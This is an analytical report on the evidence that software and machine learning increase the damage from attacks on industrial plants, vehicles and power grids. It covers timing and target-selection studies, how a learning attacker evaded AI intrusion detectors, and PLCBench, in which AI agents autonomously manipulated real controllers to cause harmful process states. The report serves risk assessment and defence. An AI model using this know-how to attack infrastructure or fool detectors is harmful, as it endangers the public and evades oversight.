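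The attack on the food plant also required different knowledge. TRITON's makers needed code written for one version of one controller. The intruder in Israel ran no malware on the controllers and relied on knowledge of refrigeration, much of which any refrigeration engineer has. Differences between plants make attacks hard to repeat, as Cary and Cebul point out, but less so for this sort of equipment. Cold rooms in different companies often use similar machines and always depend on the same physics, whereas two refineries may have little in common.

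Software that supplies process knowledge could therefore most increase the share of intrusions that cause damage where the knowledge needed is general and protection is weak. An AI model can learn refrigeration from textbooks, but not the layout of a particular refinery. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the published accounts describe a human intruder who understood refrigeration, not software that worked it out.

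The comparison between the plant's two systems is a little more informative, because the intruder, site and month were the same. The system that the intruder interfered with more deeply took most of a week to repair, while the other took one night, so access alone did not determine the damage. But the systems also differed in age, and the older one may have been quicker to restore because it was simpler.

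Sites with thin protection tend to be small, which limits the severity of each attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT says that the organisations that suffered most in the second quarter of 2026 had neglected the security of their automation, mostly for lack of money, and gives small water utilities as its main example. Conversion is probably higher and severity lower at such sites than at a refinery, so averaging over both kinds of site would predict disasters that neither is likely to produce.

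Attackers can get around the limit on damage at each site by attacking more sites. In October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets and independent shops, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cyberattacks Target Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Across Europe* (2026). CBS News' *More grocery stores in Europe report fridge and freezer temperature spikes* (2026) reports that by early November, chains in at least three European countries had similar failures, and some fridges and freezers had passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38°C). *Fresh Cyberattack Hits Supermarket Freezers Across Europe, Stores Forced To Dump Food* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that retailers had to throw food away, that Danfoss equipment was involved, and that no group had claimed responsibility.

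A shop that loses its frozen food suffers far less damage than a refinery that stops for ten days, but in this wave of attacks the total damage depended mainly on the number of attempts. It is unclear how the attackers chose the shops. If they attacked every shop they could reach that used the same equipment, the wave was large because they selected so little, and software that chose among the shops more carefully would have reduced the damage.

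## Laboratory tests of when to attack

The attackers at Petro Rabigh reportedly wanted to wait for the right time, but the plant shut down before then. Other real attacks also provide little evidence about timing, because each happened only once. Researchers have studied timing mainly on simulated cars and robots, where they can repeat an attack hundreds of times at different moments.

### Where a factor of 33 comes from

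Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, reported one of the largest gains from good timing. They attacked Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a driving simulator. Their malware gave the car false information about a nearby vehicle or pedestrian, and a small neural network decided when to start and how long to continue. The car made an emergency stop in 640 of 851 runs (75.2%), 33 times the rate in a random version of the attack (3 of 131 runs, or 2.3%). The timed attack also caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%), while the random one caused none.

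These figures match the counts in the paper, but the accident rate leaves out 283 runs in which the car reacted to an obstacle that wasn't in its way, so there was nothing to hit. With those runs included, the rate is 35.1%. Jha and colleagues also recorded an accident whenever the car's safety margin fell below four metres, because the simulator stopped at closer distances. The simulated car had no radar, which Apollo normally uses, and no driver ready to take over.

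Most of the ratio of 33 came from differences other than timing. The random attacks took place in ordinary traffic, and the researchers chose the object, the type of false information, the moment and the duration at random. The timed attacks took place in staged scenes that suited them. Jha and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, with the same scenes and the same false information but a random moment and duration. These attacks caused emergency braking in 230 of 851 runs (27.0%) and accidents in 29 of 568 (5.1%). The timed attacks caused emergency braking 2.8 times as often and accidents 10 times as often. The scene, the object and the type of false information account for the rest of the ratio of 33, a factor of about 12.

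The headline ratio is also unstable because its baseline is only three events. The true rate for the random attack could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, so the ratio could be as low as 12 or well above 100. In the fairer comparison, which has larger counts, good timing added about 48 emergency stops and about 48 accidents per 100 runs.

The accident rate also depended on the scene. In the pooled counts, the timed attack caused accidents in 83% of runs with a pedestrian and 22% of runs with another vehicle. A different mix of scenes would therefore have changed the average, even with the same software.

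### Starting at the right time, or just continuing

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from PLCBench's, tested attacks on OpenPilot, software that steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A written rule, which the researchers based on general knowledge of driving hazards, decided when the attack should begin and end. The attack used no machine learning and counts as a stored rule on the scale of autonomy. The researchers compared it with three attacks that were partly or wholly random, and also tried it with larger and smaller false commands.

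| Start | Duration | False commands | Runs | Dangerous state | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Large | 14,400 | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | Large | 1,440 | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Rule | Random | Large | 1,440 | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Rule | Rule | Large | 1,440 | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Rule | Rule | Small | 1,440 | 83.4% | 44.5% |

A dangerous state here means, for example, following another car too closely or leaving the lane.

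The first and third rows differ only in how the attack's start time was chosen. Choosing it by the rule worked no better than choosing it at random, producing fewer dangerous states and almost the same number of accidents. The gain appeared only when the rule also controlled the duration. Random attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds, but some of the rule's attacks took an average of five seconds to produce a dangerous state, so they probably lasted longer. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer attacks rather than better timing.

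The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which both use large commands. The rule multiplied dangerous states by 1.4 and accidents by 1.5, adding 19 accidents per 100 runs. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the last row, an attack with smaller commands meant to escape notice. It caused the most dangerous states but fewer accidents than the version with large commands, and accidents are the better measure of damage.

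The researchers simulated an alert driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. They left out automatic emergency braking, the safety checks in the car's firmware, encryption and intrusion detection.

### Putting the protections back

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) later tested some of these protections on the same driver-assistance software in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They gave the software false information about the distance to the car ahead, the curve of the road, or both. They took the size of the false distance readings from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, and ran each combination of attack and protection 120 times.

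With no protection, every run ended in an accident. Emergency braking with independent sensors prevented all the accidents that false distance readings would have caused, but braking that relied on the corrupted data prevented only 19% of them. Drivers without emergency braking prevented 40% to 69% of accidents, depending on the attack. Against false information about the road's curve, no combination of protections prevented more than 53% of accidents at the usual reaction time.

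More protection did not always prevent more accidents. When both kinds of information were false, drivers alone prevented 69% of accidents, but drivers with emergency braking and the software's safety checks prevented about 51%. The brakes had priority over the driver and sometimes overrode steering that would have avoided the accident.

Chen and colleagues started every attack at a set distance or place, so they did not compare different moments of attack. Their results still limit how much timing can add. If independent brakes stop every attack of a certain type, attacking at the best moment does no more damage than attacking at a random one. If the protection fails half the time, timing could matter a great deal, because it might determine whether the protection stops a given attack. None of these studies measured how much timing adds when realistic protections are in place.

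The software also had accidents without any attack in 12 of 120 runs, and ten of those came from a single scenario. Attributing every accident to the attacker will therefore overstate the damage from attacks.

### Would a simple rule do as well?

Jha and colleagues compared their neural network with random timing but not with a simple rule, such as one based on the distance to the nearest object, so their gain of 2.8 may overstate the benefit of learning.

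*Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, by Chung, Li and colleagues, compares a learned trigger with a simpler one from an earlier study. In 2019, they tested malware on a simulated version of Raven-II, a surgical robot used in research. The malware was supposed to act when the robot's arm was close to the patient. The simpler trigger relied on signs that the surgeon was using the pedal. In the hardest of three imitated operations, the arm was close enough at about 97% of the moments the learned trigger chose, against 81% for the simpler one.

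Even this modest advantage may not carry over to a real operating room. Chung and colleagues had no recordings of real surgery, so they invented the arm's movements. They tuned the learning method by trial and error, which they concede an attacker with limited information could not do. They measured distance from the object, not injury, and did not test attacking at a random moment, which might have done fairly well if the arm spends most of an operation near the patient. They also note that safety checks, if the robot had them, might detect the false data.

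*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of simple rules for when to attack. Its software interrupted the messages from a controller to three small simulated machines: a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a drone flying in two dimensions. The study compared a learned schedule of interruptions with a regular schedule and a rule that looked one step ahead, testing each against four controllers per machine. The learned schedule made every machine fail in every run. The look-ahead rule failed to bring down the drone in 42% of runs against a standard controller, and the regular schedule failed against the pendulum in 97%.

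The tests also measured how long the attacker had to interrupt the messages to cause each failure. On the pendulum, the simplest machine, the learned schedule only matched the look-ahead rule. On the harder machines, the simple schedules needed up to 2.8 times as much interruption as the learned schedule.

On the pendulum and the cart, the learned schedule began at the first opportunity in every run and continued without a break, as the rule "start at once and keep going" would have done. On the drone it also began almost immediately, so this gain did not come from waiting for a better moment. The learned schedule brought the drone down with an average of 19 steps of interruption, while an unbroken interruption from the start still left 9% of runs intact after 80 time steps. The learned software therefore probably contributed something on the drone, though more by deciding how to continue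 than when to begin. The machines were textbook examples with no operators and no mechanical protection.

The fairer comparisons suggest that learned timing makes an attack between one and three times as effective as a simple alternative does. Jha and colleagues' study is an outlier, with a tenfold difference in accidents. None of the studies compared the software with a person choosing the moment, so they cannot show that software does more damage than an expert would. Random timing remains a common baseline. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), which studies software that learns to act by copying demonstrations, also compares a more sophisticated choice of moments with random ones.

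### The few tests on slow processes

Most industrial processes behave differently from cars and robots, which are convenient to simulate. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, studied attack timing on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test problem. The attack blocked new readings from one sensor, so the controller kept acting on the last reading it had received. The researchers measured how many hours the plant took to leave its safe limits, averaging 50 simulated runs for each case.

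The researchers tested three simple rules for choosing when to attack, instead of attacking at a random moment, and compared them with the best moment in hindsight, which no real attacker could know. For the 21 attacks with complete figures, the average time to shutdown was 4.6 hours at the best moment and 5.2, 6.0 and 6.6 hours with the three rules. The best rule took about 13% longer than the best moment, so better software could have shortened the time only slightly.

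The best-performing rule also waited longest, attacking after an average of 27 hours, compared with under 10 hours for the second-best. The extra 17 hours or so inside the network brought the shutdown forward by only about 50 minutes. In 38% of runs, the best-performing rule ran out of time without finding a moment that ranked above those it had already passed over.

The choice of sensor mattered far more than the timing. Even at the best moment to attack, the time to shutdown ranged from 39 minutes to 22 hours depending on the sensor, and attacks on some sensors never caused a shutdown. The main results come from a plant coping with a disturbance in its supply of materials. When the plant ran steadily, attacks on three of the sensors took more than twice as long, and an attack on another no longer worked.

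Krotofil and colleagues write that an attacker who does not know the plant's current state would very probably cause only a nuisance. That may be right, but they did not test it with attacks at random moments, so the full effect of timing in this plant is unknown. They also did not simulate operators, who in most cases would have had hours to respond. With a working safety system, the outcome they measured is an emergency shutdown, which disrupts the plant but does not destroy it.

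The other slow process is the cooling system of a computing centre. *Availability Attacks on Computing Systems through Alteration of Environmental Control* (Chung, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2019) describes malware that searched the records of the centre that housed the Blue Waters supercomputer for past cooling failures and replayed three of them in a simulation. In all three, the cooling left its normal range roughly an hour and a half to two hours after the trigger. One of the three produced too much cooling.

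The study provides almost no evidence about the value of timing, because it had no random baseline or simple rule for comparison. The simulation also stopped at the cooling system, so it could not show the effect on the computers. The researchers thought a severe loss of cooling would reach the computers in two or three minutes, too fast for operators to prevent an outage, but they did not simulate this. The damage would also depend on how hard the computers were working at the time, which the attacker does not control.

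### Brief danger and slow danger

How much an attacker can gain by choosing the moment depends heavily on how long and how often the target is in danger. A car can be in danger for a few seconds at a time, many times in an hour, while a tank may be nearly full all night.

Software that chooses when to attack adds less when attacks or vulnerable periods are longer, because random timing then succeeds more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is vulnerable for 4 seconds in every 100 and an attack lasts 2 seconds. An attack that starts at random overlaps the vulnerable period about (4 + 2) / 100 = 6% of the time, so software that always found the right moment would succeed up to 17 times as often. Now suppose a tank is vulnerable for 8 hours in every 24 and an attack lasts 4 hours. A random attack overlaps the vulnerable period (8 + 4) / 24 = 50% of the time, so perfect timing can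 at most double the success rate.

Timing can still matter in slow processes. If the same tank were vulnerable for only one hour a month, a random four-hour attack would overlap that hour about 0.7% of the time, and perfect timing could make the attack more than 100 times as effective on average. But the attacker would have to stay hidden for an average of two weeks and might get only one chance, whereas software in a driving simulator gets a new dangerous moment in every run.

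The time available for a response also differs. A process becomes dangerous sooner if small deviations grow faster when the controller cannot correct them. Haroon and colleagues prove that this growth rate and the distance from the safety limit set a minimum on how long an attacker must interrupt control. A deviation that must grow tenfold to reach the limit takes about 0.6 seconds if it grows by 20% every twentieth of a second, roughly the rate in their test machines, and nearly four hours if it grows by 1% a minute.

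Chen and colleagues measured how much those seconds matter to drivers. When drivers were given false information about the road's curve, those who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, while those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. A well-timed attack could use up most of a driver's time to react. In Krotofil and colleagues' chemical plant, the worst simple rule and perfect timing differed by about two hours, and even perfect timing left the operators more than four hours on average. That is plenty of time if they know something is wrong, but they may not, as at Petro Rabigh, where the screens looked normal.

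Defenders can also use the data that would help an attacker choose when to attack. *Grounds for Suspicion* proposes a real-time measure of how close a process is to an unsafe state and how feasible a hidden attack would be, and tests it on the same simulated chemical plant. Such a warning is more useful in a process that takes hours to fail than in a car, where there is much less time to respond.

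Some industrial processes fail quickly, however. Krotofil and colleagues point out that a chemical reactor can burst within minutes, while a motor may take hours to burn out and centrifuges days to destroy. The most relevant evidence therefore depends on the speed of the process and how rarely it is vulnerable, rather than on whether it is in a factory or a car. The vehicle experiments are a reasonable guide to the value of timing for a process that fails in seconds, after accounting for an independent emergency stop. The chemical plant is a closer comparison for a process that fails over hours, and the results there suggest that a learned model would gain little over a simple rule.

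## Simulations of where to attack

In Krotofil and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, the choice of sensor mattered far more than the choice of moment. Researchers have also studied the choice of component on simulated power grids, where they can switch off any line or substation and calculate how much demand goes unserved. They usually assume that the attacker can already disable any component, but the people who attacked the Ukrainian and Polish grids could act only on equipment they had reached. The simulations therefore estimate how much severity depends on the choice of component when the attacker can choose freely, but not which components an attacker could reach.

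### Chance, good rules and bad rules

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated 40 areas of the eastern US power grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes (points where lines meet, typically substations). They disabled ten nodes in each area and calculated the resulting blackout, including any cascade, in which one failure overloads other components until they fail too. Disabling ten randomly chosen nodes cut off 20% of demand on average. Of four strategies for choosing nodes deliberately, the most damaging cut off 72% and the least damaging cut off 5%.

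The best strategy for choosing targets therefore made blackouts 3.6 times as severe as random selection did, and the worst made them only a quarter as severe. An attacker, whether a person or a program, who misjudges which parts of a grid matter would do more damage by choosing targets at random. The researchers set all four strategies in advance as fixed rules, so the factor of 3.6 measures the effect of selection without any learning. The simulated blackouts are also large partly because losing ten nodes at once is an extreme event, whereas the attackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 hit one transmission substation.

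Hines and colleagues examined whether the simple network models that other researchers were using to study grid attacks were accurate. These models treat the grid as a set of nodes and links, and often assume that when a node fails, its load moves to its neighbours. In a real grid, current divides among all available routes according to physical laws, so a failure can overload a distant line and leave a neighbouring node with no load.

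The simple measures were a poor guide to individual blackouts. Across all the simulations, the correlation between damage to the network map and blackout size was 0.477, so the damage explained less than a quarter of the variation in size. Many failures that barely changed the map caused very large blackouts. The models also differed on which strategy was the most dangerous. In 2009, Wang and Rong used a simple model to argue that one kind of attack caused disproportionately large failures, and their article attracted attention from government and the press. In Hines and colleagues' simulations, the nearest equivalent was the strategy that caused the 5% blackouts, although the two teams defined it differently.

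Software trained on a simple network model would learn which attacks do damage in that model, but those attacks may do very little in a real grid. Hines and colleagues' model also simplified the physics and the response of operators, so their 72% figure may be too high or too low.

### Learning and older methods

Engineers looked for the most damaging combinations of failures long before they used machine learning, because they wanted to know what to protect. In conventional optimisation, they describe a power grid as a set of equations and have a computer search for the combination that cuts off the most demand. If the equations are simple enough, the computer can sometimes prove that no worse combination exists. A learning program tries many attacks on a simulated grid and gradually favours the ones that did more damage. It can handle a more complicated simulation, but it cannot prove that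 it has found the worst case.

Yan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Q-Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grid Against Sequential Topology Attacks*, applied learning to sequences of failures on three standard test grids. They report the method is effective, but their summary gives no figure for the gain and no comparison with conventional optimisation. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Resilience analysis of power grids under the sequential attack* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues), found many combinations of substations that could cause large blackouts and that previous analyses had missed. In their summary, they attribute this to a new way of organising the search and do not mention learning, so finding overlooked combinations apparently did not require it.

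*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) used a test grid with 186 lines and an attacker who could disable nine of them. The learning program caused 21% more lost generation than one alternative and 86% more than another. Both alternatives were also learning programs, and Yu and colleagues did not test random choice or conventional optimisation as an attacker, so these figures do not establish that learning beats older methods.

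The alternative that the main program beat by 21% used the same learning method but had to choose all nine lines at the start, whereas the main program could see how the grid had responded before choosing again. That is close to the comparison between deciding during an attack and deciding beforehand, and the gain was modest. The other alternative could also react to the grid, but its training method was less efficient, and even the program that could not react beat it by about 53%. Much of the main program's 86% advantage over it therefore probably reflects a weak competitor.

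Yu and colleagues also tested a defence. Protecting nine lines chosen with the help of the learning program reduced the lost generation by 18% compared with no protection, and by 7% compared with protecting nine lines that they call random. These figures imply that protecting the "random" lines reduced the loss by about 12%, two thirds as much as protecting the chosen lines.

Scale remains a problem for all these methods. *Vulnerable Sequence Identification for Sequential Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Grid* (2025) presents learning as a tool for defenders and tests it on grids of 30 and 200 nodes, far fewer than the nearly 50,000 in the eastern US grid data that Hines and colleagues used.

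### The dispute over household appliances

The grid studies above assume that the attacker has broken into the utility. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) proposed in *BlackIoT* that an attacker could instead cause a blackout by hijacking internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switching them on together. The attacker would not need to know how the grid worked.

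A power grid must balance supply and demand from moment to moment. When demand jumps, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Even a smaller jump can overload lines and start a cascade of failures. In a simulation of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, Soltan and colleagues found that a 1% rise in demand caused 263 lines to fail and left 86% of demand unserved. They calculated that an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners to cause this rise, a number equal to 1.5% of the households in Poland. In a much smaller, nine-node model, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator.

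Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, objected that the simulations left out equipment that real grids have. The most important omission was automatic load shedding, which cuts off blocks of customers when the frequency falls so that generators can keep running for everyone else. Soltan and colleagues had also removed overloaded lines immediately, although real protective equipment allows a lightly overloaded line to stay in service for a while. They had studied falling frequency and overloaded lines separately, on different grids, when in practice each affects the other.

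To show how much load shedding mattered, Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% in the nine-node model. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected and the whole grid went dark. With it, the grid cut off 15% of demand, and every generator and line stayed in service. The grid and the attack were the same in both runs, so load shedding accounts for the whole difference.

They then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes, whose operator asked them not to name it. The table compares the two teams' main results.

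| Simulated grid | Load shedding included | Rise in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2008 | No | 1% | 210,000 | 86% of demand lost |
| Nine-node model | No | 30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnected |
| North American region | Yes | 1% | 822,000 | No customers cut off |
| North American region | Yes | 10% | Over 8 million | 5% of demand cut off |
| North American region | Yes | 30% | About 24 million | Partial outages, grid splits into separate regions, no general blackout |

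Another reason Huang and colleagues found the Polish result surprising is that operators must run a grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any single component, a requirement known as the N-1 criterion. The Texas grid, for example, holds at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while a 1% rise in its peak demand would be about 700 megawatts. A simulated grid that collapses after a 1% rise was probably not meeting the criterion.

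This criticism is convincing for the 1% case, but a "much smaller" loss can still be large. In the North American simulation, 5% of demand is about 4,100 megawatts, roughly 20 times the load lost in Kyiv in 2016. The loss would be deliberate and orderly, and the equipment leaves hospitals connected, but other customers would have no power until several organisations had coordinated their reconnection. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the protections would work as designed, though they acknowledge that some past blackouts spread because a wrongly configured device failed to act.

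Huang and colleagues' other main assumption was that the hijacked appliances would be spread evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), a reply to the criticism that Cardenas had himself co-written, focused on this assumption and accepted that the model had to include the protections. On a standard 39-node test grid with protections, evenly spread attacks caused a blackout in at most about 4% of cases, which agrees with Huang and colleagues. Attacks at a few chosen places succeeded far more often, in some cases more than ten times as often, though still not reliably.

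Shekari and colleagues tried 9,139 combinations of places to attack, and only five or six gave what they considered a reasonable chance of success. An attacker picking at random would therefore have had a 0.055% chance of choosing one of them. For a grid of 118 nodes, they put the chance at 0.0019%. They also point out that repeated failures would help customers and operators notice the attack.

Protection can narrow the gap in damage between good and bad target selection, but in this dispute it widened it. Without load shedding, an attacker could black out a country without choosing specific targets within it, so good selection could add little. Load shedding stopped nearly all the unselective attacks but fewer of the selective ones. Its designers planned for natural disturbances, not for an opponent looking for its weaknesses. The effect of protection on the value of selection therefore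 depends on whether it covers every kind of attack equally well.

The reply did not settle the question for real grids. Shekari and colleagues used a grid with 39 nodes, where three places are 8% of the nodes, while Huang and colleagues used one with more than 5,000. Neither team tested attacks on chosen places in the large grid, which is the most important case. Shekari and colleagues also showed that defenders could reduce the attacks' success rate by changing how the grid sheds load.

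Another defence is to run generators so that the lines can withstand a rise in demand. Route Fifty (2019), a news site for state and local officials, reported that preparing the same 39-node test grid for a 9% rise would increase operating costs by about 6%. The article also mentions an official at a US energy laboratory who thought such attacks were unlikely at the time but more likely in future. The effect on a neighbourhood may be slight. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) describes simulated attackers who took over one manufacturer's household energy equipment, but changed the load on a local transformer by at most 0.182 megawatts and never pushed the grid into a dangerous state. The researchers note that their model grids are unusually robust.

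### Learning from a plant's own records

The evidence from plants is thinner and concerns single processes. Cary and Cebul describe a water-treatment study in which software found 27 combinations of settings that flooded a tank. The software needed little information about the plant, and had no drawings or engineer to explain them. The researchers built their model from the plant's data historian alone, the database of sensor readings and commands that engineers use to review past operations.

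All 27 combinations had the same result, an overflowing tank, and the researchers had picked both the tank and the kind of harm. The software chose only the settings, so the number 27 doesn't measure how much it added. Cary and Cebul do not say how many combinations a plant engineer could have listed in an afternoon, or how often random settings would have flooded the tank. The main benefit was probably letting the attacker rehearse without the plant. Cary and Cebul list several things the attacker would still have to do, including stealing the data, getting malicious code to the right part of the network and writing it for the plant's own equipment.

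In the second study, from 2017, researchers trained software on the data passing between a controller and its equipment until it could produce false sensor readings that an alarm system accepted as normal. They told the software what outcome they wanted. On a water-treatment testbed, the false readings made the controller change the quality of the water, and on a gas pipeline testbed they made it raise the pressure beyond the safe limit. The alarm did not sound in either test.

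Cary and Cebul name two limits on this method. First, the false readings must stay close enough to normal to avoid triggering the alarm, so the attacker might be unable to do any harm if the alarm is more sensitive or the process normally runs well inside its safe limits. Second, the attack reaches only the equipment under one controller, and attacking through several would require coordination that may be too difficult to hide. They add that one controller could be enough in some plants. In both tests, people had chosen the target, and the software kept the attack from being noticed. That could raise conversion, since operators who see nothing wrong do not step in.

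### A learning attacker against an AI defence

Many plants now use, or plan to use, machine learning to detect intruders. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested a learning attacker against such defences on a laboratory rig that mixes liquids. The rig had a real Siemens controller and commercial network equipment, whereas most earlier studies of this kind had relied on simulation. The attacker aimed to wear out equipment and spoil the product slowly, without setting off an alarm. The researchers trained it with three levels of knowledge about the defence and measured how much it lowered five AI detectors' recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches.

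| What the attacker knew about the defence | Fall in recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its inner workings | 17% to 28% |
| Some of its workings | 29% to 69% |
| Everything | Up to 99.95% |

Suppose a detector previously caught 90 of every 100 attacks. If the falls in its detection rate are relative, it would still catch 65 to 74 from the least informed attacker, and could catch almost none from the best informed. Knowledge of the defence made a larger difference than learning did for an attacker who lacked that knowledge. An outsider with this software would still run a high risk of detection, particularly in an attack meant to last for weeks.

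These figures measure detection, so a 99.95% fall in recall does not mean a 99.95% chance of a wrecked machine. The tests covered only neural-network detectors. Pasikhani and colleagues did not include defences that check whether the readings obey the physics of the process, which might catch an attack that looks normal on the network. They also used their attacker to train better detectors, so the work may also help defenders.

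### Worse outcomes, or similar ones sooner?

In a fixed simulation, the simulated grid or plant determines the worst possible attack, so learning can find more damaging attacks than older methods only where those methods miss the worst case. Shekari and colleagues simulated all 9,139 combinations on their 39-node grid, so their search included the worst case, and learning could only have found it faster.

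Larger problems leave more room for learning to improve on older methods. Yu and colleagues estimate that checking every possible attack on their 186-line grid would take about 10 million billion simulations, or more than 300,000 years at one millisecond each. Their program ran its whole experiment in 14.5 hours on one ordinary computer. But nobody would check every attack, so a fairer comparison would be with a good conventional search given the same 14.5 hours. If that search reached 80% of the worst possible loss, perfect learning could increase the damage by at most 25%, and if it reached 95%, by at most about 5%. None of these studies measured how close the older methods come to the worst possible loss, so the gain could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

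The largest differences in this literature came from methods that select targets without learning. Hines and colleagues obtained a factor of 3.6 with a fixed rule, and Shekari and colleagues found a few good combinations by trying every one. There is somewhat better evidence that learning finds similar outcomes sooner or with less information. The water-treatment software used only recorded data, and the programs that train on simulated grids don't need equations that a computer can solve exactly. But those programs need a realistic simulator, and building one for a particular grid takes data and engineering knowledge that most attackers lack.

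For now, machine learning will probably shorten an attacker's preparation more than it raises the worst-case damage. That judgment should change if researchers show that, on a grid with thousands of nodes and working protections, a machine-learning program finds attacks that cause much larger blackouts than those found by a good conventional search with the same data and computing time.

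## AI agents tested on industrial controllers

The programs that learned to attack simulated power grids could disable any line or substation just by picking it. An attacker who reaches a real controller must still get it to accept commands and work out which of its stored values affect the machinery. Zhou and colleagues built PLCBench, published in August 2026, to test whether AI agents can do both. An AI agent here is a language model that can run programs, look at the results and take its next action without a person's approval.

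### How PLCBench works

The researchers connected four commercial controllers from different makers to a computer that simulated a physical process. Each controller ran a real control program, received simulated sensor readings, and sent back commands that changed the simulation. This arrangement, called hardware-in-the-loop, let the researchers repeat attacks hundreds of times on real controllers without breaking any machinery.

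The researchers simulated four processes: the water level in a single tank, a heated process, a vessel where both level and temperature matter, and four connected tanks. For each one, they set a harmful goal, such as keeping the level above a certain height. An agent had up to 100 actions and one hour, and it succeeded if the harmful condition lasted 30 continuous seconds. They judged each run by applying fixed rules to independent recordings of the process, so an agent's own report of success did not count.

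Each agent started with the controller's network address, a description of the process, the goal and a limited view of the process as it changed. It had no information about how to communicate with the controller, what the controller's program did or which stored values mattered. The researchers ran each of five models three times on each of the 16 pairings of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs.

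| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Pairings with at least one success | Pairings with three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 produced 38 of the 75 successes, and the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs (19%). The overall rate of 31.3% therefore depends on which models the researchers included. Attackers can choose their model, so GPT 5.5's success rate of 79% (95% interval, 67% to 92%) is more relevant for a well-equipped attacker.

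Agents succeeded at least once in all 16 pairings, but each pairing had 15 runs, and repeated runs make at least one success more likely. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds 79% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in three tries, and about a 50% chance of succeeding in all three. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three tries in nine of the 16 pairings, about as many as its average rate predicts. The researchers restored the controller and the process before every run, whereas a real attacker may get only one try.

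### Where the runs stopped

The researchers recorded how far each run got.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the service through which the controller communicates | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 | 4 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
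| Met the harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Of the 98 runs that stopped before reading any data, 96 involved the same two controllers. On those two, GPT 5.5 read data in 16 of 24 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight of 24, while the other three models read none in 72 runs. Zhou and colleagues cannot say whether the communication method or the device caused the failures, because each method appeared on only one real controller. They also ran 60 tests on a software controller that used one common communication method for every process. The agents affected the process in all 60 and met the goal in 30.

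Once an agent had made a relevant change, success depended more on the model than on the type of controller. GPT 5.5 met the goal in 38 of 40 such runs (95%), while the other models did so in 37 of 97 (38%).

This difference between models also explains why agents that made a relevant change succeeded slightly more often on the real controllers (54.7%) than on the software one (50%), although the real ones were harder to use. The two difficult controllers had already stopped most of the runs by weaker models, so GPT 5.5 accounted for 29% of the runs that got this far, compared with 20% on the software controller. If its share on the real controllers had also been 20%, the success rate would have been 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 38%, or about 49.5%, almost the same as on the software controller. Any study that reports success only among runs that passed an earlier hurdle can have this problem, and a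 harder hurdle can inflate the success rate more.

Of the 62 runs that made a relevant change but missed the goal, 22 never kept the process abnormal for five seconds. The other 40 did, but the agent could not hold the full harmful condition for 30 seconds. The controller kept acting to correct the process, and its program included some protection against extreme conditions.

The four connected tanks were the hardest process. Agents had to keep one tank too full while holding another within a narrow range. They did this in 11 of the 33 runs with a relevant change, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank. DeepSeek V4 Pro disturbed a process in 20 of its 23 runs with a relevant change but met the goal in only five. These results fit Assante and Lee's view that disrupting a process is much easier than achieving a planned result.

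### What the agents chose

People had chosen both the controller and the harm, so the agent chose only which stored value to change, what to change it to and when. Choosing the value was apparently easy, since in 137 of the 141 runs in which an agent changed anything, it changed something that affected the process.

PLCBench is weak evidence that agents are good at choosing components. Zhou and colleagues describe their laboratory set-ups as deliberately writable, so an agent that could read data could change the process with little further difficulty. They also counted a change as relevant if it reached a value that the process used, even if the agent had no reason for picking it. A refinery has many controllers with different jobs, and PLCBench does not test whether an agent could tell which of them matter.

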